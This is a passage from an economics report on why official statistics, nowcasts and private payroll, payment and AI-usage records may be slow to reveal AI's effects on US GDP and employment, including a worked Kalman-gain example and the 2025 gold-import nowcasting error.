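which they calculated from total trade. If capital goods made up 60% of this total, they would count 60% of the computer imports against investment. The results, in percentage points of annualised growth, were as follows.

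| Quarter | Computers, data centres and power | Software | Net trade in computers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 0.57 | 0.42 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| 2025 Q2 | 0.43 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| 2025 Q3 | 0.34 | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| 2025 Q4 | 0.63 | 0.12 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| 2026 Q1 | 0.65 | 0.53 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

The total averages 0.56 points, but 0.35 of that comes from software of every kind, including payroll systems and video games. Without software, the average is 0.21 points, which would add about 0.26% to the level of GDP over five quarters, close to Furman's 0.3%. The two figures agree partly by luck, since his model also allows for higher interest rates that hold back other investment. A single quarter can be very misleading. In late 2025 the total fell from 0.42 to 0.14 even though companies bought more equipment, because imports also jumped.

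There is less evidence on AI services. Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. Gross output is total sales, so it overstates these companies' contribution to GDP. A developer that sells $10 billion of services and pays $6 billion to cloud companies adds $4 billion to GDP. Research papers are also delayed. Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis in June 2026 and published it on 12 November.

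### What better accounts would still miss

A separate AI line would show how much companies spend on AI, but Coyle and Poquiz describe three gaps it would not close. The first is quality change. Suppose customers spend $1 billion on an AI service in each of two years, and the service becomes twice as useful. Statisticians who recognised the improvement would record a 50% fall in price and a doubling of real output, while those who missed it would record no growth. Statisticians can compare the features of cars from one year to the next, but AI services change quickly and in ways that are hard to list. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because of added AI features. If some of the increase reflects a better product, the official figures could overstate inflation and understate growth.

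Coyle and Poquiz suggest using customer ratings and performance benchmarks to adjust prices. Both would require little from the companies that answer surveys. However, a model that scores twice as high on a test is not necessarily worth twice as much to a customer, so statisticians would need evidence linking scores to value.

Trade statistics are also too coarse to connect a company's chips, data centre, electricity and staff, which can all be in different countries. The proposed remedy is to extend the tables that trace which industries in which countries supply one another, so that they show how much a country depends on foreign AI infrastructure. Such tables take years to compile, so they would be more useful for understanding a transition than for noticing one.

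The last gap concerns how companies work. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of Qantas, which saved fuel by using AI to plan flight routes. National accounts would show lower fuel purchases and perhaps higher productivity, but not that AI was the reason. Some improvements would reduce measured output. If a household that used to pay a lawyer $500 for a contract gets an equally good one from AI for $5, recorded spending on legal services falls by $495. GDP recovers only if the household spends the money on something else, although the household is better off either way. This drop in measured output is separate from the J-curve's unmeasured investment.

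To see such changes, Coyle and Poquiz would ask workers what tasks they do and how long each takes, and would measure companies' internal processes, including through workflow audits. These would be the most informative of their proposals and probably the most burdensome for respondents. An audit takes far longer than answering a survey question, and companies may regard its results as trade secrets. Agencies could start with an easier step they do not currently take, using transaction records to identify which AI services companies buy. Coyle and Poquiz also want Britain and the EU to separate research on software from purchases of software copies.

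### The dispute over the Annual Integrated Economic Survey

A recent US dispute concerned a single line on the form for the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which asks companies how much they invested in software. The survey also covers businesses' revenue, expenses and other investment. It replaced seven older surveys, replies are mandatory, and BEA uses the results to calculate GDP, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Supporting Statement A*. In August 2025 the Census Bureau proposed to shorten the form from survey year 2025, partly by dropping the line on software investment.

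The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, objected in its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) that the Bureau would no longer track one of the fastest-growing types of investment. The fortnightly business survey measures how many firms use AI, whereas the annual survey could measure how much they spend on it. FAI asked the Bureau to keep one combined question on software, add one on AI and test more detailed questions with a limited number of firms. It conceded that companies may find it increasingly hard to separate AI from other software. The Bureau took further comments until 20 February 2026 (The Census Project, *FRN on the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*, 2026).

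FAI got part of what it wanted. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Content Changes Between the 2024 and 2025 AIES*, the 2025 survey drops the software question and adds one about spending on AI technologies for almost every industry it covers. The Bureau says its discussions with stakeholders showed that the software question was no longer needed. The new question should give the first broad official figure for how much US businesses spend on AI. But it covers expenses, so a company that treats the cost of developing its own AI as a long-term investment might leave that cost out. Statisticians will also have no software figure from the same firms to compare with the AI figure.

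The extra burden seems small. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2026) estimates 358,750 responses and 807,188 hours of work a year, or 2.25 hours per response. If the AI question takes five minutes, it accounts for about 30,000 of those hours, or just under 4%. Adding several more questions, as FAI suggested, would take proportionately more time, and many firms would have to search their records to produce figures they do not normally keep.

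The survey will also be slow. Businesses report their 2025 spending during 2026, and the Bureau cannot measure growth in AI spending until it has collected a second year of answers in 2027. The Bureau has added questions on the types of buildings and equipment companies buy, but will ask them only every five years, so the next year they cover after 2025 will be 2030.

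## How nowcasting works and what it cannot see

A nowcast is a model estimate of a current statistic, such as this quarter's GDP, before the official figure appears. On 25 November 2026, the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) estimated fourth-quarter US growth at an annual rate of 2.9%, about two months before BEA's first estimate was due. Nowcasts remove most of the publication delay. Whether they would reveal an AI-driven transition sooner depends on how much of it the official figures capture and whether past relationships between statistics still hold.

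### From a data release to a new estimate

The monthly figures behind a nowcast are released on different dates. The Atlanta Fed's calendar for November 2026 lists a survey of manufacturers on the 2nd, foreign trade on the 4th, retail sales and industrial production on the 17th, and household income and spending on the 25th. The figures also cover different months, since the trade report takes about five weeks to compile and the manufacturing survey takes only days.

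The New York Fed combines such figures with a dynamic factor model, which assumes that a few unobserved common factors drive many statistics at once. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, describe a version with 35 series and five factors. In simplified form it has two equations:

y_t = μ + Λ·f_t + e_t

f_t = Φ·f_{t−1} + u_t

Here y_t is the list of statistics for month t, μ is their averages and f_t is the factors. Λ measures how strongly each statistic responds to each factor, and e_t is the movement specific to each statistic. In the second equation, this month's factors depend on last month's, through Φ, plus a new shock u_t. The full model also has a slowly changing trend for GDP growth.

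Each Friday the New York Fed compares the week's releases with its model's predictions. It multiplies each difference, called a surprise, by a weight and adds the results to the nowcast. In a made-up example, a model has one factor, estimated at 0 with a variance of 1. Monthly factory output grows by 0.2% plus 0.5 times the factor, plus noise with a variance of 0.75. Annualised GDP growth is 2% plus 1.5 times the factor. The model therefore predicts growth of 0.2% in factory output and 2% in GDP.

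Suppose the agency then reports that factory output fell by 0.2%, a surprise of −0.4 points. The fraction of the surprise that the model adds to its estimate of the factor is

K = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5² × 1 + 0.75) = 0.5

The factor falls by 0.2, so the GDP nowcast falls by 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 points, to 1.7%. If the factory series were noisier, with a variance of 2.25, K would be 0.2 and the nowcast would fall by only 0.12 points.

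### Building GDP from its parts

GDPNow imitates BEA's method. It forecasts 13 components of GDP, such as consumer spending and exports, weights them by size, and adds them up. For each component, "bridge equations" link the monthly source data to the quarterly figure. A factor model is used only to fill in data for months that agencies have not yet published. The Atlanta Fed makes no subjective adjustments.

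Some GDP components have little useful monthly data. TABE's *The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow model during the pandemic* (2021) gives the example of investment in intellectual property, which includes software and research. For these components, GDPNow combines a forecast from monthly data with one based only on earlier quarters' GDP data, weighting the two by their past accuracy. A sudden surge in AI software spending could therefore go largely unnoticed until BEA published its estimate.

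The timing of a change within the quarter matters too. O’Keeffe and Petrova (2025), in *Component-Based Dynamic Factor Nowcast Model*, approximate a component's growth in the first quarter as

⅓·Nov + ⅔·Dec + Jan + ⅔·Feb + ⅓·Mar

where each month stands for growth over the month before. If output jumped by 3% in March and stayed there, first-quarter growth would rise by only 1 percentage point before annualising, and the other 2 points would appear in the second quarter.

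### How accurate nowcasts are

Between 2011 and mid-2025, GDPNow's final estimates differed from BEA's first figure by an average of 0.77 percentage points. The error was smaller in calm years, at 0.51 points for 2014–2019 and 0.65 points from 2021 to early 2025, according to Higgins (2025) in *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter*. Forecasts made 80 days before the release in 2014–2019 were about as accurate as those made 20 days before it in 2021–2025.

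Almuzara and co-authors report mean squared errors for the New York model. The table gives the square roots of those errors, in percentage points of annualised growth. This measure gives more weight to large misses, so it is higher than the average error. The equivalent for GDPNow's final estimates is 1.17 points.

| Time before BEA's first figure | 2006–2019 | Late 2020 to early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
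| Two months | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| One month | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| One day | 1.1 | 2.8 |

These results come from a reconstruction: the New York Fed ran its 2023 model on the data available at the time in earlier years. Before the pandemic, most of the improvement in accuracy came at least a month before the release. Afterwards, waiting for more data barely helped. For early 2022, the reconstructed nowcast showed growth of 4.1% the day before BEA reported a fall of 1.4%. Human forecasters also missed the fall and expected growth of around 1%, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Evaluation of GDP Nowcasts during Pandemic* (2022).

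Errors of this size, like GDP revisions, would hide a half-point acceleration in any one quarter but not a jump of five or ten points.

### The gold imports of early 2025

In January and February 2025, traders moved large amounts of gold into the United States. *The Switch* (Higgins, 2025) reports that gold imports averaged $29.1 billion a month. A narrower official series, which left out most of this gold, had never exceeded $9 billion in 35 years. BEA excludes such gold from the imports it uses to calculate GDP, but GDPNow at the time did not, so it counted the gold as foreign goods that Americans had bought in place of domestic production.

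On 28 February the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow estimate dropped from 2.3% to −1.5%, and the next update lowered it to −2.8% (Mish, *How Did Gold Imports Exacerbate the Huge Decline in GDPNow Nowcast*). Gold contributed to the first drop but not the second. The Atlanta Fed explained that the estimated contribution of net exports had fallen from −0.41 to −3.70 percentage points (quoted in Calculated Risk, *A Comment on GDPNow*, 2025). Within a week it was publishing a second version of the model that excluded gold, and it made that version the standard on 30 April.

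| Estimate of growth in the first quarter of 2025 | Annual rate |
|---|---|
| GDPNow, final | −2.7% |
| GDPNow without gold, final | −1.5% |
| New York Fed factor model, 18 April | +2.6% |
| O'Keeffe and Petrova's component model, 18 April | −3.2% |
| BEA's first estimate | −0.3% |

Gold explains only half of GDPNow's error. Companies were also stockpiling ordinary goods before new tariffs took effect. Unused imports should be counted in inventories, which cancels their effect on GDP, but the monthly inventory data included too few of them. BEA added its own adjustment, and in its first estimate inventories contributed 2.25 percentage points to growth, compared with 0.30 in GDPNow.

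The two New York models were wrong in opposite directions. O'Keeffe and Petrova's model subtracts imports, as BEA does, and it already excluded gold. The standard factor model does not subtract imports. It gives surprisingly high imports a small positive weight, so it avoided most of the distortion, but for the wrong reason. When O'Keeffe and Petrova assumed that inventories would fully offset the surprise imports, their estimate rose to −0.8%, close to BEA's figure. They could make that correction because they had a good idea why companies were importing so much.

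### Whether AI chips can mislead a nowcast

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) cites research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, who found that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Unlike gold, imported chips enter the GDP calculation, but the matching investment cancels them out, so a nowcast goes wrong only if the import appears in the data before the investment does. According to PulseAugur's *AI Imports Surge, Complicating US GDP Forecasts*, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis argued in mid-2026 that imports were appearing first, biasing GDP estimates downwards until the investment figures caught up. SemiAnalysis presumed that GDPNow made some allowance for the problem, but the Atlanta Fed bans judgemental adjustments, which rules out an ad hoc one.

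The record so far shows no consistent downward bias. The nowcasts below are the latest for each quarter in Econbrowser's *On the Eve of the 2025Q4 Advance Release*, Climateer Investing (2026) and Yardeni QuickTakes' *Booming AI Imports Depressing US GDP, Though Not Final Sales*. The last two nowcasts may not be GDPNow's final estimates.

| Quarter | GDPNow | Early official figure | Later official figure |
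|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q4 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| 2026 Q1 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 2026 Q2 | 1.4% | 1.5% | 2.2% |

In the last quarter of 2025, when AI imports surged, GDPNow overestimated growth. The government shutdown is a more likely cause than the imports, since lower government spending took 0.9 points off growth, according to The Capital Spectator's *US Growth Slows in Q4, but Early Q1 Data Signals a Rebound*. The first quarter of 2026 fits SemiAnalysis' argument better. Nine days before the release of BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 1st Quarter 2026* (2026), GDPNow was 0.8 points below the figure BEA would publish. BEA then cut the figure to 1.6% and later raised it to 2.1%, mainly because it had overestimated imports (BEA (2026)).

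Even after subtracting 1.3 points for net exports, GDPNow nearly matched the official second-quarter growth of 1.5% that INDmoney's *US GDP Growth Slows to 1.5%* reports. By October, BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put that quarter's growth at 2.2%, so the nowcast had closely predicted an official figure that BEA later revised.

Forecasters cannot predict the missing investment from chip imports alone. Econbrowser's *Does Slowing AI-Related Imports Mean Slowing Investment?* finds that one quarter's imports of computers and chips do not reliably predict the next quarter's investment in information equipment and software. AI-related imports and investment roughly balance in the accounts once both are reported. BEA's November revision raised both for the third quarter of 2026, and their contributions to growth were about equal in size, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting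 for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

### Weekly indicators in the pandemic

In March 2020 even monthly data were too slow, so economists turned to weekly data. Daniel Lewis, Karel Mertens and James Stock built the Weekly Economic Index from ten daily and weekly series, including unemployment claims, fuel sales, rail traffic and electricity use. They scaled it to annual GDP growth, so a reading of −10 meant that GDP would be about 10% lower than a year earlier if that week's conditions lasted all quarter. The index fell steeply in late March, a month before the first official GDP figure for the quarter was published. Its spring readings implied a fall of roughly 10%, and BEA later estimated the fall at 9.5%.

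The US economic collapse of March 2020 was unusually easy to measure. New unemployment claims rose from under 300,000 to more than 3 million in a single week, far beyond normal weekly variation. Rail traffic and fuel sales would be much less useful for detecting AI that doubled the output of software engineers.

A model updated weekly from mostly monthly data gave erratic estimates. In the New York Fed's reconstruction, the nowcast for the second quarter of 2020 was −2.2% on 3 April and −16.4% two weeks later. In early May, after the April jobs figures, it fell to −143.1%, which is impossible because output cannot fall by more than 100%. It ended near −36%, compared with BEA's first estimate of −32.9%. The range meant to contain the true figure with 68% probability was never more than 6.5 points wide at the dates reported.

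This result also benefited from hindsight. The 2023 model contains a special "COVID" factor that operates only from March to September 2020, and the first sign of recession in the reconstruction came when that factor switched on. Nobody could have specified the factor in advance. The New York Fed's original model had no such factor, and the bank suspended that model in September 2021 because the pandemic data had made it so hard to estimate.

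### What a nowcast inherits

A nowcast's error has two parts:

nowcast − true growth = (nowcast − official figure) + (official figure − true growth)

Modellers can measure and reduce the gap between a nowcast and the official figure. Suppose true growth is 4%, BEA reports 2.5% because the accounts miss some of the gain from AI, and the nowcast is 2.4%. The nowcast's published error will be 0.1 points, but anyone relying on it will underestimate growth by 1.6 points. Better modelling would only bring the nowcast closer to 2.5%. If a frontier developer's internal research never enters the accounts, no GDP nowcast can detect it.

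The first part may have little room for improvement anyway. O'Keeffe and Petrova found that by the end of the quarter, the average forecast in the Blue Chip survey of professional economists was closer to the latest revised GDP figures than BEA's first estimate was.

Nowcasts can also be wrong because their weights come from past relationships. Disappointing employment figures would lower a factor model's nowcast even if AI were letting companies produce more with fewer people. Labour data accounted for 18.5% of the New York nowcast's movement in 2021–2022, so the error could be substantial.

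Changes made to the New York model after the pandemic could also delay recognition of an abrupt transition. The model now gives extreme readings less weight so that they do not move its estimates too much. When one series repeatedly departs from its predicted value, the model raises its estimate of the noise in that series. If AI first affected a single statistic, such as software investment, the model would therefore tend to discount the change. Large surprises in many related series would have more influence because the model would attribute them to a common factor.

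### Re-estimation and other targets

Modellers update the weights in their nowcasts. The New York Fed re-estimates its model every quarter, and the model's trend for GDP growth can drift as the economy changes. Revisions to the model's parameters and its treatment of outliers caused 19% of the nowcast's movement in 2021–2022, up from about 6% in 2017–2019, so the model did adapt. But its estimates of how other statistics relate to GDP depend on official GDP figures, which arrive once a quarter, so a year of new economic behaviour adds only four observations to a sample that begins in 1985.

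Component models depend less on old correlations, especially late in the quarter, because the rule for adding up GDP does not change. They are more vulnerable to mismatches between the monthly data and BEA's definitions, as with gold. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow and the Gold Factor* (2025) cites Higgins's 2021 warning that GDPNow would remain prone to errors whenever unusual events hit the economy. Running both types of model and investigating when they disagree would be more informative than relying on either alone.

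Forecasters can also track a measure other than GDP, such as final sales to private domestic purchasers, which leave out trade, inventories and government spending. Yardeni QuickTakes cites an estimate that these sales were growing at 2.9% in the second quarter of 2026, twice as fast as GDPNow's figure for GDP. This measure avoids the import problem, but it counts a chip made in Taiwan the same as one made in Arizona, so it is a better measure of American spending on AI than of American production.

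Work on AI's economic effects has so far produced more trackers than nowcasts. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) uses published GDP data to follow the AI investment boom. Soto and colleagues add indicators that could eventually feed a nowcast, such as Korean export prices for memory chips, which indicate AI hardware costs. They also suggest watching whether the productivity gap widens between industries highly exposed to AI, such as finance and information, and other industries. In July 2026 they found no clear change in that gap.

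A nowcast of business adoption would save little time, because the Census Bureau already publishes its survey within weeks. A nowcast of AI investment or output would save much more time, but the US national accounts have no separate line for AI to predict. Modellers would need a series of official AI figures to estimate the nowcast's weights, and the Census Bureau's new question on AI spending will supply only one observation a year.

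## Payroll, payment and AI usage records as earlier signals

Nowcasts predict official figures, so they miss whatever those figures miss. Private records come directly from transactions. A payroll company records a new employee, a card company records a subscription to an AI service, and an AI company records what a user asked its model to do. These records can reveal a change within weeks, including in groups too small for a national survey to measure. But they usually cover only one company's customers, and some of the companies that publish them profit from the spread of AI.

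| Record | What it captures | Usual delay | Main gap in coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Who works where, in which job and for what base pay | Weeks | Small and new firms |
| Business payments | Which AI services a firm pays for | Weeks | Free tools and personal accounts |
| AI conversations | What users ask a model to do | Months | Users of other companies' models |
| Job postings | Vacancies that employers advertise | Days to weeks | Jobs filled without an advertisement |
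| Layoff notices | Large planned job cuts | None, as notice comes before the cut | Small cuts and jobs that employers never fill |

### Young workers in payroll records

ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, serves firms that employ more than 26 million people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its anonymised records to follow a fixed set of firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample included between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any time. The "canaries" are workers aged 22 to 25. AI might affect them first because they have little practical experience and rely more on formal knowledge, which AI reproduces well.

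The researchers matched each job title to an occupation and scored each occupation's exposure using GPT-4's ratings of how susceptible its tasks are to language models. They sorted the occupations into five groups by exposure and compared each group's employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall, compared with what would have happened if the exposed groups had kept pace, is

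1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

or 19%. The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so the researchers see no sign of widespread job losses.

A national total would hide a gap of this kind. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, workers aged 22–25 held 7.4% of the jobs in a similar ADP sample in November 2022, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. A difference of 21 percentage points in their employment growth therefore amounts to about 0.9% of all jobs in the sample (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21) over three and a half years, or about a quarter of a percent a year. That is close to the average benchmark revision to the official jobs count.

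The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because firms dismissed more of them. The rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell, so layoff figures would have given little warning. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) also suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of rising unemployment.

The decline was concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. For each additional standard deviation of automation, employment growth among 22–25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The link was weaker for older workers. Using AI to assist workers had no significant link to young people's employment.

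### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive because other changes since 2022 could have produced the same pattern. Education is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Without adjustment, employment of 22–25-year-olds grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the difference to 9.1 points, with a standard error of 5.3, so it is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level.

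This adjustment could make the estimate more or less accurate. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared for work, their poor schooling would explain part of the gap, and the smaller estimate would be better. But if AI is particularly good at what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers therefore treat the two estimates as a range. They also find a gap in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which worse university education cannot easily explain.

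The pandemic also distorted hiring. Relative to the least exposed jobs, the most exposed ones gained about 13 points by mid-2020 and then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, but exposed jobs continued to decline for more than three years afterward. A temporary boom does not explain the last 17 points, although a longer-running change in office work might.

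Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes the result only from 17.9 points to 17.8. But the sensitivity measure comes from earlier rate changes that mainly affected goods-producing industries, so it may not capture the effect on office jobs. The gap kept widening after rates peaked, which is stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation.

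Remote work is another possible explanation, since managers may find it harder to train beginners who are not in the office. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for it greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. With their measure of remote work, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap of 15.2 points. They attribute the disagreement to Lambert and Schindler's use of online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls.

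Even if AI caused the whole gap, the 19% might not hold for the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey, and the survey estimate's margin of error includes zero. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree most about education, health care and public administration, partly because the survey's population weights changed.

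The payroll sample also contains few firms with under ten employees and excludes new firms. If young people had moved from large firms to start-ups, the payroll data would show lost jobs even though the workers had only changed employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's customers may still include too few new businesses to rule out such a move.

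### Studies that find little effect

The Budget Lab at Yale University looked for disruption across the whole labour market. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the share of people in the occupations most at risk should shrink. The lab found broad stability over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) adds that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI was widely used. An update on 14 October 2026 again found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

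Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Denmark's linked surveys and registers to study the pay and hours of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. In the 2025 version of their study, using AI chatbots had no significant effect on either, and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The data ended in 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now.

These findings are compatible with the payroll study. A loss of 0.9% of jobs would hardly change the national mix of occupations, and the pay of people who already have jobs is weak evidence about people whom firms never hired. In a Federal Reserve staff review, Carollo and colleagues similarly judge the effects on the labour market to be small and somewhat mixed. They find some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and a few occupations, and expect most of the change to come later.

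Fairlie and Wu (2026) present a more direct challenge in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using official survey data for June to August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates was not unusually high compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase that summer. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work, which supports one of the rival explanations.

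AI may have changed which jobs young people get without making many more of them unemployed. In the payroll data, growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the losses in more exposed ones, so total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%. The official survey also has too few respondents of each age in each occupation to confirm or reject the payroll pattern.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in their August summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that interest rates, education and remote work do not naturally predict losses concentrated among the young and in jobs where AI automates tasks. They also cite Census Bureau research that found a broadly similar pattern in government records. They do not regard any single study, including their own, as definitive.

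### The monthly dashboard

On 10 June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of AI Economic Indicators. The set includes the tracker of economic transformation described earlier and the Canaries Dashboard, which the lab runs with ADP Research and updates monthly. At its launch, the dashboard covered 25,000 firms that had employed 4.6 million workers in November 2022. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports the results for July 2026. Richardson published the June results about three weeks after June ended.

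| Employment compared with a year earlier | June 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All ages, highly exposed jobs | −0.2% | +0.1% |
| All ages, least exposed jobs | +0.6% | +1.1% |
| Ages 22–25, highly exposed jobs | −4.3% | −3.0% |

In July, young people's employment in exposed jobs was lower than a year earlier for the 34th month in a row. The decline was 1.3 points smaller than in June, but one month is not enough to establish that the decline is easing.

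Not all of the decline is specific to exposed jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that over a year, employment of women aged 22–25 fell by 5.4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth. For men of the same age, it fell by 3.1% in the most exposed fifth and grew by 1.1% in the least. The gap between the two fifths was therefore 1.8 percentage points for women and 4.2 for men, even though young women's employment in the most exposed fifth fell faster than young men's.

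Payroll data have greatly shortened the publication delay, but detecting a change can still take many months. With the broadest set of adjustments, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024, and the lab thinks other causes probably explain the earlier losses. The first version of the study appeared in August 2025, so researchers took between about eight months and a year and a half to report a change that ADP had already recorded.

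Official data on individual occupations took even longer. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) covers May 2025 figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics released a year later. Employment in 18 occupations that the bureau considers exposed to AI fell 0.2%, while total employment grew 0.8%.

Private data series can also have breaks when researchers change their methods. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, first reported a headline gap of 13%, then 16% in its November 2025 version. Both figures came from a statistical model that removed changes affecting a whole firm. The model's results later proved sensitive to how the researchers processed the data, and in 2026 they switched to the simpler comparison that gives 19%. The headline figure therefore rose by 6 points in a year, but the gap grew by 4 points when measured consistently.

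Private payroll figures also depend on official ones. ADP Research explains that firms that choose to outsource their payroll tend to grow faster, so it uses the government's near-complete job count to correct its national employment report. That report comes out quickly. ADP published its September estimate, a gain of 90,000 private-sector jobs, on 30 September, along with a downward revision for August, as Kazin (2026) reports in *Private sector added 90,000 jobs in September, above expectations, ADP says*. The official figure later showed a gain of 29,000 jobs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026), although it also includes government workers.

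Quartz's *A new jobs report shows modest growth* observed that ADP's report became one of the few available readings on hiring during the 2025 shutdown. ADP's report could not have replaced the official count permanently, because without it ADP would have had nothing to correct its sample against. The Canaries Dashboard does not yet correct its sample this way, although the lab plans to reweight it.

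ADP does not allow the researchers to publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check them, but anyone can download the Stanford lab's results by occupation. ADP also supports the lab financially and may review the study to protect confidential information.

### Payments for AI services

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill-payment software to American businesses. Its AI index measures the share of its customers that pay for AI, through subscriptions or by buying model access for their own software. That share was 46.6% in December 2025, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, and it had passed half by September 2026. The records also identify the seller. In December, 36.8% of these businesses paid OpenAI, 16.7% paid Anthropic and 4.3% paid Google.

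Ramp's index draws on invoices, which are more reliable than managers' recollections, and Ramp publishes its figures within weeks. But the index misses free tools, AI bundled with office software, and employees who use their own accounts. Ramp says it probably undercounts the use of Google's AI for this reason. Like the official adoption rate, the index counts light and heavy users equally, although payment records could also show total spending.

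Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, attributes the gap between Ramp's index and the official survey to the Census Bureau's old question about "producing goods or services". But the bureau's broader question closed only about a fifth of the gap, leaving almost 29 points. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in who is counted. Ramp's customers have chosen a young technology company to manage their spending, so they are likely to buy other new software early, while the Census Bureau samples employers of every kind, including the smallest.

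Ramp sells software for managing business spending, so it has a commercial interest in high adoption figures, which attract attention and suggest that businesses have a new cost to control. Its article on the Census figures also directs readers to a company report on spending trends. The payment records may still be accurate, but this interest is a reason to rely on them more for changes over time than for the national level of adoption.

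### Conversations with AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI can observe what people do with AI, which payment records don't show. For the Anthropic Economic Index, an automated system matches conversations with Anthropic's model, Claude, to tasks in O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation involves. A student's request to fix a program might count as a software developer's task.

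The system then classifies how the person used the model. If a user asks for a finished product description and accepts the result, the conversation counts as automation. If the user writes a draft and improves it with Claude over several exchanges, it counts as augmentation, because the model is assisting with work the person is still doing. In the first release, in early 2025, 43% of conversations were automation and 57% were augmentation. Anthropic publishes totals for tasks, omitting tasks with too few conversations.

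OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), applied automated classifiers to about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts. It sorted them into asking for information or advice (49%), asking the model to produce something (40%) and expressing feelings or thoughts (11%). The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, so growth in ChatGPT's total traffic would have greatly overstated growth in its use for work. The study left out business accounts, which are the most relevant to productivity.

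One company's data isn't representative of AI use as a whole. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 37% of conversations in the first Anthropic index, while programming made up 4% of messages in the OpenAI study. Part of the gap arises because the two studies defined their categories differently, but Claude was also especially popular with programmers. If programmers moved from ChatGPT to Claude, Anthropic's figures would show a rise in AI coding even if nobody had written any more code with AI.

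The index's March 2025 release covered only people using Anthropic's own app, while later releases added businesses that connect Claude to their software. Businesses use such connections largely to automate tasks, so comparing totals across releases could make automation appear to jump. The releases that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used came out three to six months apart, so the index is much slower than payroll data.

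Usage records also do not show what happens to workers. Two studies used Anthropic's data to identify exposed occupations and reached different conclusions about how firms were adjusting. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found that heavily exposed occupations had 6.7% lower real wage growth after 2023 but no detectable change in employment. The payroll study found a clear difference in employment among young workers but little difference in their base pay. The studies could both be right because they cover different workers and measures of pay, but a count of conversations could not have predicted either result.

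Both companies decide what to publish, and both benefit if the public sees AI as useful and not too harmful to workers. Some of Anthropic's findings do not obviously serve that interest. For example, EconoTimes reports that the company found tentative evidence that hiring of people aged 22 to 25 has slowed in occupations exposed to AI.

### Job postings and layoff notices

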